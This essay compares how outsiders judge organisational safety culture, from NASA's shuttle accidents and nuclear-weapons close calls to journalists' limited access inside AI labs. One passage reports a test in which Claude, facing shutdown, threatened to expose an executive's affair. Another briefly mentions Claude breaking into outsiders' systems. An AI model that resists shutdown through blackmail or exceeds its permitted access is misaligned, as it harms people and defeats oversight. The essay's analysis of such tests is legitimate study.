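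She gave two reasons why it went on so long. Congress and the White House had left NASA short of money and dependent on frequent launches, and both managers and engineers had learned to treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as part of the job. NASA's structure also hid how serious the problem was. Engineers might argue all day over a thick package of charts at the lowest level of review, but by the time the issue reached the top, it took up two pages and ten minutes. NASA's safety staff could have been a check on this, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference the night before the launch.

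Vaughan's account is mostly persuasive, but she sometimes explains warnings away too readily. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a failed joint could cause a catastrophe. Vaughan argues that this did not alarm his colleagues, because "catastrophe" was an official category that covered more than 700 other shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not official terminology. When she sent him her draft, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets." The other participants she consulted had mostly minor corrections. An outsider who tries hard to understand why insiders found a warning routine may start to see it the same way.

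### The trouble with hindsight

People who know that a decision ended badly tend to look for the mistakes that led to it. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. Its investigators noticed the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to judge the remaining risks in every component.

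The teleconference shows what goes wrong when people look only at failures. Participants compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. Challenger then launched with the joint at 31°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added the flights without damage to the comparison. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1%.

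Schedule pressure, optimistic managers and ignored memos turn up in most accident investigations, but they also turn up in organisations that never have an accident. Researchers who study only accidents can easily overlook this. To know whether these are useful warning signs, they need to study both kinds of organisation.

### Columbia and the return of the pattern

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned them down. Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February.

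The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA had normalised foam strikes just as it had normalised O-ring erosion. The original design had ruled out such strikes, but as shuttles kept returning safely, staff came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem and classed them as "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002 the largest strike so far damaged a booster, but NASA gave it a lower status than earlier strikes and postponed the deadline for dealing with the problem until after Columbia's flight.

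According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's first briefings described a cautious organisation in which any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The investigators found that safety staff in the same year often accepted serious risks without adequate analysis. NASA's account would not have helped a visitor to spot this, and a visitor, unlike the investigators, could not have demanded the records.

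Vaughan wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so its conclusion is not independent confirmation of her theory. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recounts that the board's chairman read her book two weeks after the accident and that she later joined his staff. She signed a non-disclosure agreement, hid her new position from the journalists who kept calling her as an outside expert, and found that she could no longer criticise the board. She wrote that she had not gone native because she already "was native".

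The board had better evidence than the resemblance between the accidents, because its staff had also studied other technical faults from the same period. They found that NASA had stopped launches to fix some of them, including damaged wiring and cracked parts in the fuel system. NASA could therefore put safety first when a fault clearly threatened the shuttle, but it did badly when the evidence was ambiguous and the shuttle kept returning safely. An observer who saw only how NASA dealt with the wiring could have left with an excellent impression of its safety culture.

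### What reviewers saw before Columbia

Reviewers had noticed weaknesses in NASA's safety culture years before the second accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board lists four reviews:

- In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation.
- In 1996 NASA's standing safety panel reviewed a plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and found no unacceptable new risk.
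- In 1999, after several close calls, a team of specialists warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk, and called its culture "too insular".
- In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation found that no truly independent safety body could stop a mission.

Vaughan had also ended her 1996 book by warning that budget cuts and pressure to launch were back, and that the same system would produce another accident.

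Observers can detect a weak safety culture before a disaster, as three of the four reviews did. The 1999 team also identified the habit of reasoning that led NASA to accept the foam. But the board's summary doesn't show any of them singling out foam, and none could have said which flight would fail. Vaughan's prediction would have been hard to prove wrong, because it had no date and she thought reforms could make another accident less likely but never rule it out. A critic who gave the same warning to every organisation with a tight budget would also have been right about NASA.

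The 1999 review shows how hard it is to act on such findings. Its members came from NASA, its contractors and the Defense Department, so insiders could see the problem. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) cautions that the shuttle's past success did not rule out serious faults in its procedures. But in a statement that SpaceNews published as *Associate Administrator for Space Flight*, NASA stressed that the team had fully endorsed further flights once NASA dealt with the team's immediate concerns. Both statements were accurate, but a manager who wanted to keep flying could quote the second.

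After the Columbia disaster, Vaughan suggested that NASA station ethnographers throughout the agency and replace them every year, before they grew too used to the place. Regulators move the inspectors they station at nuclear plants for a similar reason. The manager of the International Space Station wanted to try the idea, and Vaughan submitted a proposal in January 2004. The manager dropped it a month later because the findings might conflict with those of a larger study by a NASA contractor.

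### The organisations that rarely failed

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations do very dangerous work with so few accidents. They studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the power company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three let the researchers in repeatedly over several years, and the researchers went to sea on the carriers to watch crews launch and land aircraft.

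They called these "high-reliability organisations" and credited several practices:

- Authority moved to whoever knew most. Carriers have a strict hierarchy, but during busy flight operations officers deferred to junior specialists, and even a low-ranking sailor on deck could stop a landing.
- Several people checked the same thing and talked constantly, so that one person's mistake was likely to catch another's attention.
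- Crews trained all the time, partly because so many of their members were new.
- People could report their own mistakes without fear. In the best-known example, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson admitted to losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day its officers commended him at a ceremony.

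The tool story is good evidence because the response was expensive and everyone could see how the sailor was treated. But the Berkeley group had selected organisations for their good records, which is the opposite problem to studying only accidents. Because the group did not also watch less reliable organisations, it could not tell whether these practices caused the good records. Less reliable organisations might also have been slower to invite the researchers.

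### Scott Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, took the rival view that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to recover. The history of nuclear weapons seemed to count against Perrow's view, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war or nuclear explosion.

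Through declassified documents and interviews with people who had served in the nuclear forces, Sagan found a long series of close calls that the clean record had concealed. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The same week, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a Californian base where it had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

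Sagan concluded that adding backups can create new ways to fail. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its job was to watch over the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. If it had hit the base, the crash could have caused the same loss of contact as an attack. Sagan also concluded that military units often played down their mistakes, so their commanders learned less from those mistakes than the Berkeley researchers would have expected.

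La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. The group had described what a few unusually reliable organisations did and had not offered this as a recipe for others. That is a fair defence, but it limits what an outsider can conclude from the research. Finding the same practices in another organisation would be encouraging, but it would not show that the organisation was safe.

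The Columbia Accident Investigation Board borrowed from both schools and decided that neither theory fully explained the accident.

### Whether access explains the disagreement

The Berkeley researchers entered with their hosts' permission and watched people who knew they were being observed. Sagan read records the military had kept secret for decades. This difference in access probably affected what they found. A carrier crew can show a visitor a well-run landing, but few commanders would bring up a near-disaster from 25 years earlier, and many wouldn't know about it.

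I would not put it all down to access, though, and neither should a reader choosing between the two accounts.

Sagan counted close calls, while the Berkeley group mainly asked how crews prevented accidents, so they could both be right about the same organisation. They also studied different work, since carrier crews land aircraft every day and find out within seconds whether they have made a mistake, but nobody can practise a nuclear war in the same way.

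Vaughan's study also breaks the expected pattern, because she relied on archives, as Sagan did, yet judged NASA's managers less harshly than the official investigators had. Researchers who use documents are therefore not always harsher than those who watch people at work. The more useful difference between the two methods is that archives cover years and include bad days. On Norway's Snorre A oil platform, even a survey of the whole staff gave a favourable picture before a gas blowout in 2004.

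### How weapons scientists came to feel at ease

In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, began fieldwork at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs them. He wanted to know how people grow comfortable with work that frightens outsiders, and published his research as *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could not watch scientists design weapons. Instead, he moved to the town of Livermore, where he lived alongside laboratory employees, ate in the cafeterias open to visitors, went to local churches and social events, and interviewed scientists about their lives and careers. He also spent time with the protesters who wanted to close the laboratory. The laboratory had much less control over whom he met in the evenings than over who entered its offices.

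He found that the scientists held a wide range of political views, and that many had thought about the ethics of their work. But they mostly treated these ethical questions as private and seldom discussed them with colleagues. New recruits waited months for a clearance, learned what they could not tell their families, and gradually came to share the laboratory's view that nuclear weapons prevented war.

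Nuclear tests played a large part in this. A designer spent months or years preparing a device, defended it before sceptical colleagues, and waited anxiously to see whether it would work. When it exploded as predicted, the designer felt relief and a sense of mastery, and gained standing in the laboratory. Gusterson compared the tests to initiation rituals. The tests gave scientists good reason to believe they could predict how a bomb would behave, but he argued that this confidence also led them to believe that nuclear deterrence was under control, which the tests could not show.

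Gusterson could not see the classified work, so he could not judge whether the weapons were safe. He shows how people acquire confidence, some of which may have been justified. But restricted entry limited his research less than one might expect, because he was studying beliefs that people also held outside work.

### What carries over to AI labs

Something similar could happen in an AI lab when a model passes its safety tests. Staff who predicted the results correctly have learned something about the model, but they may also become confident about dangers the tests do not measure. An observer could ask them what remains uncertain after a good result. If different teams readily give specific answers, that is mildly reassuring.

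The history of the O-rings also suggests which records to ask for. An observer would learn more from a series of decisions about the same problem than from one worrying result, since every lab will have some worrying results. The series would be especially useful if staff wrote down beforehand what result would make them stop, because the observer could then check whether they moved the limit each time the evidence reached it. As with NASA, it would help to look at problems that delayed a launch as well as those that didn't.

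Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers wrongly treat their technology as too new for the lessons of older industries. One of their examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. An AI lab uses similar reasoning when it treats the trouble-free release of its last model as evidence that the new one is safe, because the new model may differ in ways that nobody has yet found.

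One important difference between AI labs and other hazardous organisations, however, is that AI labs have had few of the accidents they most fear, so researchers cannot compare labs that had one with labs that did not. Sagan's work suggests studying close calls instead, but labs would have to record them honestly and let someone read the records.

Work in AI labs also changes much faster. NASA flew the same basic joint for almost five years, which gave Vaughan a long series of comparable decisions to study. Few AI models last that long. Carrier crews could refine their routines because each day's landings were much like the last, and labs have less chance to do that.

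Finally, there is no agreed limit beyond which an AI model is unsafe. NASA's engineers could measure erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and they had started from a design that allowed none. Without such a starting point, it is hard to tell, as it was with DeepNetwork's 30% score, whether an AI team that discards a failed test is normalising a danger or correcting a mistake. Observers who arrive after an accident will find this much easier to decide, but they are more likely to decide wrongly.

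## Reporters inside AI labs

Ethnographers have rarely got into AI labs, but reporters have visited several times since 2019, for between a few hours and several weeks. Their articles are the closest thing the public has to fieldwork. Readers can compare them by the terms the company set, what the reporter saw in person and what staff admitted. These details also help readers judge whether an article shows how the lab handles danger or only how its people feel.

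### Karen Hao's three days at OpenAI

In August 2019 Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spent three days at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research, and Microsoft had just agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Hao that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access. Her article, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, appeared in February 2020.

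Hao's access was narrower than Brockman's remark suggests. OpenAI gave her a meeting room on the first floor but barred her from the second and third, where everyone had their desks. Staff came down for interviews, and an employee watched her between them. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao writes that she later learned the security guard had her photograph and instructions to look out for her.

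She therefore saw very little of OpenAI's work. Her main finding came from internal documents and nearly three dozen interviews, many with former staff and other people outside the building. Many people insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation. They described a company that still preached openness but had become competitive and secretive. For example, OpenAI kept interns out of the meeting where it announced its next big research project to staff. It also based pay partly on how well employees had absorbed its charter, which sets out its mission.

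INSAG hoped that nuclear plants would not reward output alone, and paying people for commitment to a mission seems consistent with that. But it may also teach people to sound committed, and Hao could not sit in on a pay review to check whether it did.

Her evidence of secrecy is strong, but its implications for safety are less clear. In August 2026 The Information published a long report on Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. According to the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), Amodei pushed OpenAI to review research for "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm, while the company still encouraged staff to share their work. He also made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private. Some of the secrecy Hao found may therefore have been a safety measure,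 and some may have protected a commercial lead, but a visitor would have met the same restrictions in either case.

OpenAI's reaction after publication may be more revealing. Hours later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent all staff an email that Hao quotes in her book. He agreed that she had fairly criticized the gap between OpenAI's image and its reality, but he wanted to adjust the public message rather than the company's practices. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious problem. OpenAI then refused to speak to Hao for three years.

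Altman wrote the email for his staff, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI handled bad news than anything Hao saw as a visitor on the first floor. But the bad news was an embarrassing article, and a chief executive who reacts to bad press by looking for the leaker might react differently to a failed safety test.

OpenAI also let other reporters in. In 2023 Ross Andersen visited for The Atlantic, and Steven Levy wrote a long profile for WIRED. Levy asked several executives whether someone could comfortably work at OpenAI without believing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, was coming. Most thought not, and wondered why such a person would want to work there. The executives found the question itself odd, which comes close to meeting Schein's test for an underlying assumption. Levy learned this through ordinary interviews, which shows that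 a short visit can reveal assumptions beneath the espoused values if the reporter asks the right question. But he could not infer from the leaders' expectations about the future how they would treat a warning.

### Kevin Roose at Anthropic in 2023

Kevin Roose of The New York Times had better access to Anthropic than any reporter has described since. He spent several weeks talking to executives and engineers and sat in on product meetings before the company released its Claude 2 model on 11 July 2023, the day his profile appeared. In *Machine Gods*, Roose and Newton (2026) describe Anthropic at the time as a cramped office with fewer than 200 workers, who obsessed over AI safety and treated business as an afterthought.

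Roose watched engineers finish the chatbot's interface at the cafeteria tables while another group discussed what could go wrong on launch day, including overloaded servers and Claude threatening or harassing people. He heard this safety discussion firsthand, but his account does not show whether anyone in the group could have postponed the launch.

Readers mostly remember how worried the employees were. One employee told Roose that worrying about AI often kept him awake. Another estimated over lunch that there was a 20% chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade. Roose compared himself to a food writer sent to a fashionable restaurant whose kitchen staff would only talk about food poisoning.

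*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the same period from the inside. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, recalls a co-founder assuring him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. He also recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. Vendrov warns that he is working from memory and has no idea what Anthropic is like in general. He favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing them does not go against the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he signed.

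That filter also affects what visitors hear. An employee bound by such an agreement can safely describe a sleepless night or a conversation about the fate of the world. Mentioning a failed test or an argument over a release date is much riskier, though an observer of safety culture most needs to hear about such events. Reporters could therefore learn a lot about how employees feel and little about how the lab handles safety, even if everyone they met was trying to be honest.

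Roose's profile describes Anthropic as it was before most of its current staff joined. The company had more than 2,000 employees by late 2025 and more than 5,000 a year later.

### The Verge and a team it could not watch

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), in The Verge, profiles Anthropic's nine-person societal impacts team, which studies how AI affects jobs, elections and people's emotional lives. The team's leader, Deep Ganguli, described its task as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise.

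Anthropic's press staff stayed with Field throughout her visit. They took her to a conference room, and most of the headquarters was closed to her. She asked to see the team's workspace, then for a photograph of it, then for a photograph with the screens blacked out and anything sensitive cleared from the desks. Anthropic apologetically refused each request. One researcher said she had a tungsten cube on her desk, and Field noted that she couldn't verify even that.

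Ganguli told her that in four years he had never felt unsupported by Anthropic's leaders. He may well have meant it, but he was talking to a reporter whom the company was escorting round the building. Other remarks were less flattering and more useful:

- Most of the team said they had too little time and too few people for the work they wanted to do.
- They would mostly like Anthropic to make more use of their research in its models and products. Ganguli met the chief science officer every month, and the two often discussed how to bring that about.
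- Ganguli did not talk to Amodei regularly. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already planning to.

Together, these suggest that the team had friendly superiors but uncertain influence, much like the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed at other technology companies. This is easier to believe because the team's members did not present it as a complaint.

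Field's article also contains the best evidence about safety practice in any of these profiles. The team had built Clio, a tool that sorts users' conversations with Claude into topics while protecting their privacy. Two of its members worked with Anthropic's safeguards staff, using Clio to look for undetected misuse. They found a network of bots using the free version of Claude to produce spam, which the company's automated safety filters had missed. After they published the finding, Anthropic improved its detection of coordinated misuse, and one of the researchers said Clio had become an important part of its monitoring.

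Here a reader can follow a fault from discovery to publication to repair, and can look up the paper. But the finding was only mildly embarrassing, and fixing the fault was in Anthropic's interest. Publishing a finding that threatened a profitable product would be stronger evidence about the company's safety culture. When Field pressed team members on whether executives would support work that reflected badly on the company, they were not worried, mostly because they had not yet had reason to be. She noted that their work needs Anthropic's approval, and that many technology companies support transparency only until it hurts their business.

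### The Atlantic and The New Yorker

In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong (2026) described a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down". A safety researcher there told him that things were moving uncomfortably fast. This remark is closer to evidence of the values the company practises than one about lost sleep, because readers can check the company's speed against public release dates. But they would need something to compare it with, such as how many weeks each model was tested, or a test that the team shortened to meet a deadline.

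Gideon Lewis-Kraus began visiting Anthropic in May 2025 for a New Yorker article, *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, which appeared in February 2026. Anthropic allowed outsiders on only two of its ten floors, and an escort accompanied him even to the bathroom. Researchers explained the experiments they use to study what goes on inside Claude, but he did not see managers deciding whether a model was safe to release.

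Lewis-Kraus also obtained an unusually frank remark about one of Anthropic's best-known safety tests. In the test, researchers gave Claude control of a fictional company's email, where it could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless he relented. A member of the alignment-science team told Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read AI blog, posted the remark in March.

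Calling the experiment a publicity stunt goes too far, although a hostile reader could take this as an admission that it was one. Road safety campaigners also choose crash-test films that people will remember. Claude did produce the threats, and Anthropic released the code so that others could run the test.

The remark changes how readers should interpret the result. If the researchers wanted a vivid example, they probably designed the scenario to produce one, so the share of runs in which Claude resorted to blackmail is a poor guide to how often it would do so in an ordinary office. Few of the other admissions that reporters obtained affect how a published finding should be interpreted. Critics could also quote the remark to criticize the company, so a press officer is unlikely to have suggested it.

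Anthropic continued to give reporters access in 2026. In June, Bloomberg released *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (Chang, 2026), a 47-minute film built around interviews with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. It covers, among other things, how the company says it intends to put safety first. The two founders are a natural source for those intentions, but they are less well placed to describe what happens several levels below them. In October, the journalist Kelsey Piper also went inside the company, and the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on her piece.

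| Visit | Terms of access | Seen in person | What staff admitted | Bearing on safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao at OpenAI, 2019 | Three days on one floor, with an employee watching | A meeting room and shared areas | Growing secrecy, often from people who would not give their names | Good evidence of secrecy, little about testing |
| Roose at Anthropic, 2023 | Several weeks, including product meetings | Preparations for a launch | Lost sleep and fear of extinction | Staff discussed what could go wrong; unclear who could delay the launch |
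| Field at Anthropic, 2025 | Press staff always present, workspace closed | Lobby and conference room | Little time, limited effect on products | A gap in monitoring that staff published and the company then addressed |
| Lewis-Kraus at Anthropic, 2025–26 | Two of ten floors, with an escort | Researchers presenting experiments | The blackmail test was meant to impress policymakers | Changes how to interpret one published test |

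Access to Anthropic shrank as the company grew. In 2023 Roose could listen to engineers prepare a launch, but two years later Field could not get a photograph of an empty desk. The tighter restrictions don't reflect badly on Anthropic's safety culture, because its models had become far more valuable to thieves and letting reporters wander among unlocked screens would be careless. But later visitors had to rely almost entirely on what people told them.

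### Reporting without the company's help

The most specific published accounts of how a lab tested a model under pressure came from reporters the lab had not invited. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4o, which the company had released that May. Members of the safety team said they had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure, meant to catch catastrophic risks, to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one person involved in the testing said the team had squeezed it into a single week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

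The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both reports describe how OpenAI spent its time, evidence that the profiles mostly lack. They also gave the company specific claims to dispute, and its replies did not refute the main facts. Neither report shows whether the shorter tests missed anything, and a week of automated testing could in principle find more problems than a month of manual testing. But an invitation to a launch party before testing is hard to reconcile with a process in which a bad result can stop the launch, just as it was hard to believe that any NASA employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble.

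Reporters who work this way depend on whoever is willing to talk. Angry employees may be more willing to call a journalist than contented ones, and employees are unlikely to contact one about a test that went smoothly. Readers therefore learn that a launch was rushed, but not how many others weren't. Hao's book partly addresses this problem by drawing on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current or former OpenAI employees, though she could not choose them at random.

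Reporting without the company's help does not guarantee evidence about practice either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, drew on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That is plausible in a company that had more than doubled its staff in a year. But it is a general impression from five people, and it is harder for a reader to check than a specific fact such as the length of a test. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, in equally general terms, that the company remained true to its vision.

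Reporting on Anthropic's leadership has a similar limit. The Washington Post described in November 2026 how Amodei leads staff through essays, long Slack messages and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Information had described the same talks in August. Its report also includes an exchange that a press officer would not have arranged. At a closed meeting with investors and advisers, a director suggested improving AI's image by advertising its promise for drug discovery. Amodei immediately refused because he thought the stakes this time were closer to human survival. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of tombstones.

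Amodei refused in private and against the advice of investors, which suggests that he believes what he says about the dangers. One investor told The Information that he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A leader's sincerity probably helps, and INSAG thought that safety culture flows down from senior managers. But it may also make staff reluctant to tell a leader they revere that his safeguards are failing.

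### Why a worried employee is weak evidence

Several of these articles rely on employees telling a visitor that they are afraid of what they are building. Such statements are weak evidence that the company takes danger seriously or that something is badly wrong, though readers tend to draw one of these conclusions.

How much an observation should change a reader's view of a lab depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the lab's safety culture is sound divided by its probability if the culture is unsound. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reporter would meet someone worried on 90% of visits to a sound lab and 80% of visits to an unsound one. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. A reader who began by giving the lab an even chance of being sound should raise that to 53% after learning that the reporter met someone worried. If such meetings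 were instead slightly more likely at an unsound lab, the reader should lower the estimate by a similarly small amount.

The true ratio at Anthropic is probably close to one. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it neglected safety, and they recruited many of their first employees from people who already feared AI. The fear a visitor finds there therefore reflects whom the company hired. Nolan notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so an employee who repeats the warning is consistent with the company's public position. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, thinks the sense of doom attracts talented people to Anthropic and gives them purpose, and only sometimes drives them away.

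An episode from September 2026 shows how little a visiting reporter adds. After a researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had publicly confirmed some of his claims. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. No reporter had to press him to say this, and Newton points out that he had been giving such warnings for years.

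Hubinger's statement is hard to explain as advertising, although cynics sometimes dismiss this talk as a way to make AI sound powerful enough to end the world. It came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that it might complicate the sale. Anthropic went public in November anyway, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion after the first day, so the warning apparently did the company little financial harm.

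Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. This is more informative than a percentage because it describes the state of the work, and Hubinger is in charge of much of that work. But it concerns how hard the problem is, and even a very careful lab might have no plan. A careful lab would differ from others by acting on the lack of one, for example by delaying a model or giving the team more staff.

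Employees' calm is no better evidence about a lab's safety culture than their anxiety. Staff may be calm because their lab has excellent procedures or because they have never thought about the risks. Ganguli's confidence in his bosses is therefore about as uninformative as the sleepless nights of Roose's engineer.

A public argument in October 2026 gave reporters better material than either. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, listed actions by Anthropic that made him doubt its commitment, and Amodei replied with his own list. Mowshowitz sets out both. Calvin mentioned that Anthropic's revised safety policy no longer committed it to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. Amodei defended the policy change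 as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled some of the other matters better. He pointed to strong safeguards against biological weapons and to the delay in releasing the Mythos model, a delay he said had been expensive.

Outsiders can look up most of these items, but they cannot see how Anthropic reached the decisions. A reporter with a day inside could ask who first proposed delaying Mythos, whether anyone objected, what the company gave up by waiting, and what would have ended the delay sooner.

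### Reporters with a declared tie

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts a podcast with Roose, opens his column on the September warnings by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He also links to a longer ethics statement. This is good practice and adds only one line to the column.

The disclosure lets readers discount what Newton writes about Anthropic or its competitors, but they cannot tell from it how much to discount. Nothing in the column seems to protect Anthropic. Newton quotes the departing researcher's charge that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly, and says AI companies are flawed messengers about the dangers because people can reasonably suspect them of marketing. Still, one critical column cannot show what someone without the tie would have written.

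Newton also admits that the resignation made little impression on him at first, which he attributes to living in a "bubble" where such warnings are common. Many journalists who cover AI closely must have the same problem, even if they aren't engaged to someone in the industry, and no standard disclosure form covers it. They go to the same parties and hear the same predictions every week, much as NASA's engineers kept seeing the same eroded O-rings.

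Publishers also have ties to AI companies, and some of those ties could encourage harsher coverage. The New York Times published Roose's profile of Anthropic, and a few months later it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI.

### Labs that reporters have not profiled this way

No reporter appears to have published a comparable account of safety work from inside Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division or xAI. The closest are two works about Google DeepMind. The documentary *The Thinking Game* (2024) followed its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his scientists over five years, and Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Both are mainly about Hassabis and the company's scientific achievements, such as predicting protein shapes, rather than how it decides whether a model is safe to release. For Meta and xAI, readers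 depend on interviews with executives, official statements and people who talk without permission.

Comparing labs by their press coverage is risky. Anthropic has let in more reporters than its rivals, and it employs many people who like to discuss catastrophic risks. Readers of the profiles will therefore learn a lot about its staff's fears and almost nothing about those of xAI's staff. Anthropic may be the more careful company, but the coverage would differ in the same way if its staff simply talked more.

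## How access changes what reporters write

Nobody has measured whether reporters with access to an AI lab write about it differently from reporters without access. Researchers have made this comparison for war and business reporting, where there are many more articles to compare, and found that reporters with access write somewhat more warmly about their hosts. In Iraq, the two groups differed more in whom they quoted and which subjects they covered than in tone.

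### Reporters with the troops in Iraq

In 2003 a Pentagon programme attached nearly 600 journalists to the American and allied units invading Iraq. Others stayed in Baghdad hotels. A smaller group, mostly from big newspapers and news agencies, hired cars and guards and went where they liked. All three groups covered the same war in the same weeks, which makes the invasion unusually useful for studying how access affects reporting.

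The embedded reporters ate and slept beside the soldiers and relied on them for protection. The sociologist Andrew Lindner writes in Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq* that they had to accept a military escort and that the government could dismiss them at any time for any reason. Critics worried that the reporters would grow too fond of the soldiers (a form of capture) and see only what their unit saw (selective exposure). George Wilson, who was embedded for the National Journal, compared himself to the second dog in a dogsled team. He saw a lot of the dog in front but could not leave the team to look at anything interesting they passed.

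### A warmer tone

In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues analysed 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War in 1991. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military on six scales, such as bad to good, and how trustworthy it made the troops look. They also rated how "episodic" it was, meaning how far it described particular people and events rather than the wider context.

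*A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) made a similar comparison using 452 articles from the invasion of Iraq and from three weeks of the occupation in November 2004.

| Average rating | Pfau: embedded | Pfau: not embedded | Haigh: embedded | Haigh: not embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone towards the military (1–7 in both) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 4.48 | 4.13 |
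| Trustworthiness of troops (1–5, then 1–7) | 4.66 | 3.92 | 4.68 | 4.15 |
| Episodic framing (1–5, then 1–7) | 4.56 | 2.82 | 4.42 | 3.29 |

Embedded reporters wrote more favourably in both studies, but their average article was still close to 4, the neutral midpoint of the tone scale. The gap was much smaller in the second study, where embedding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in tone.

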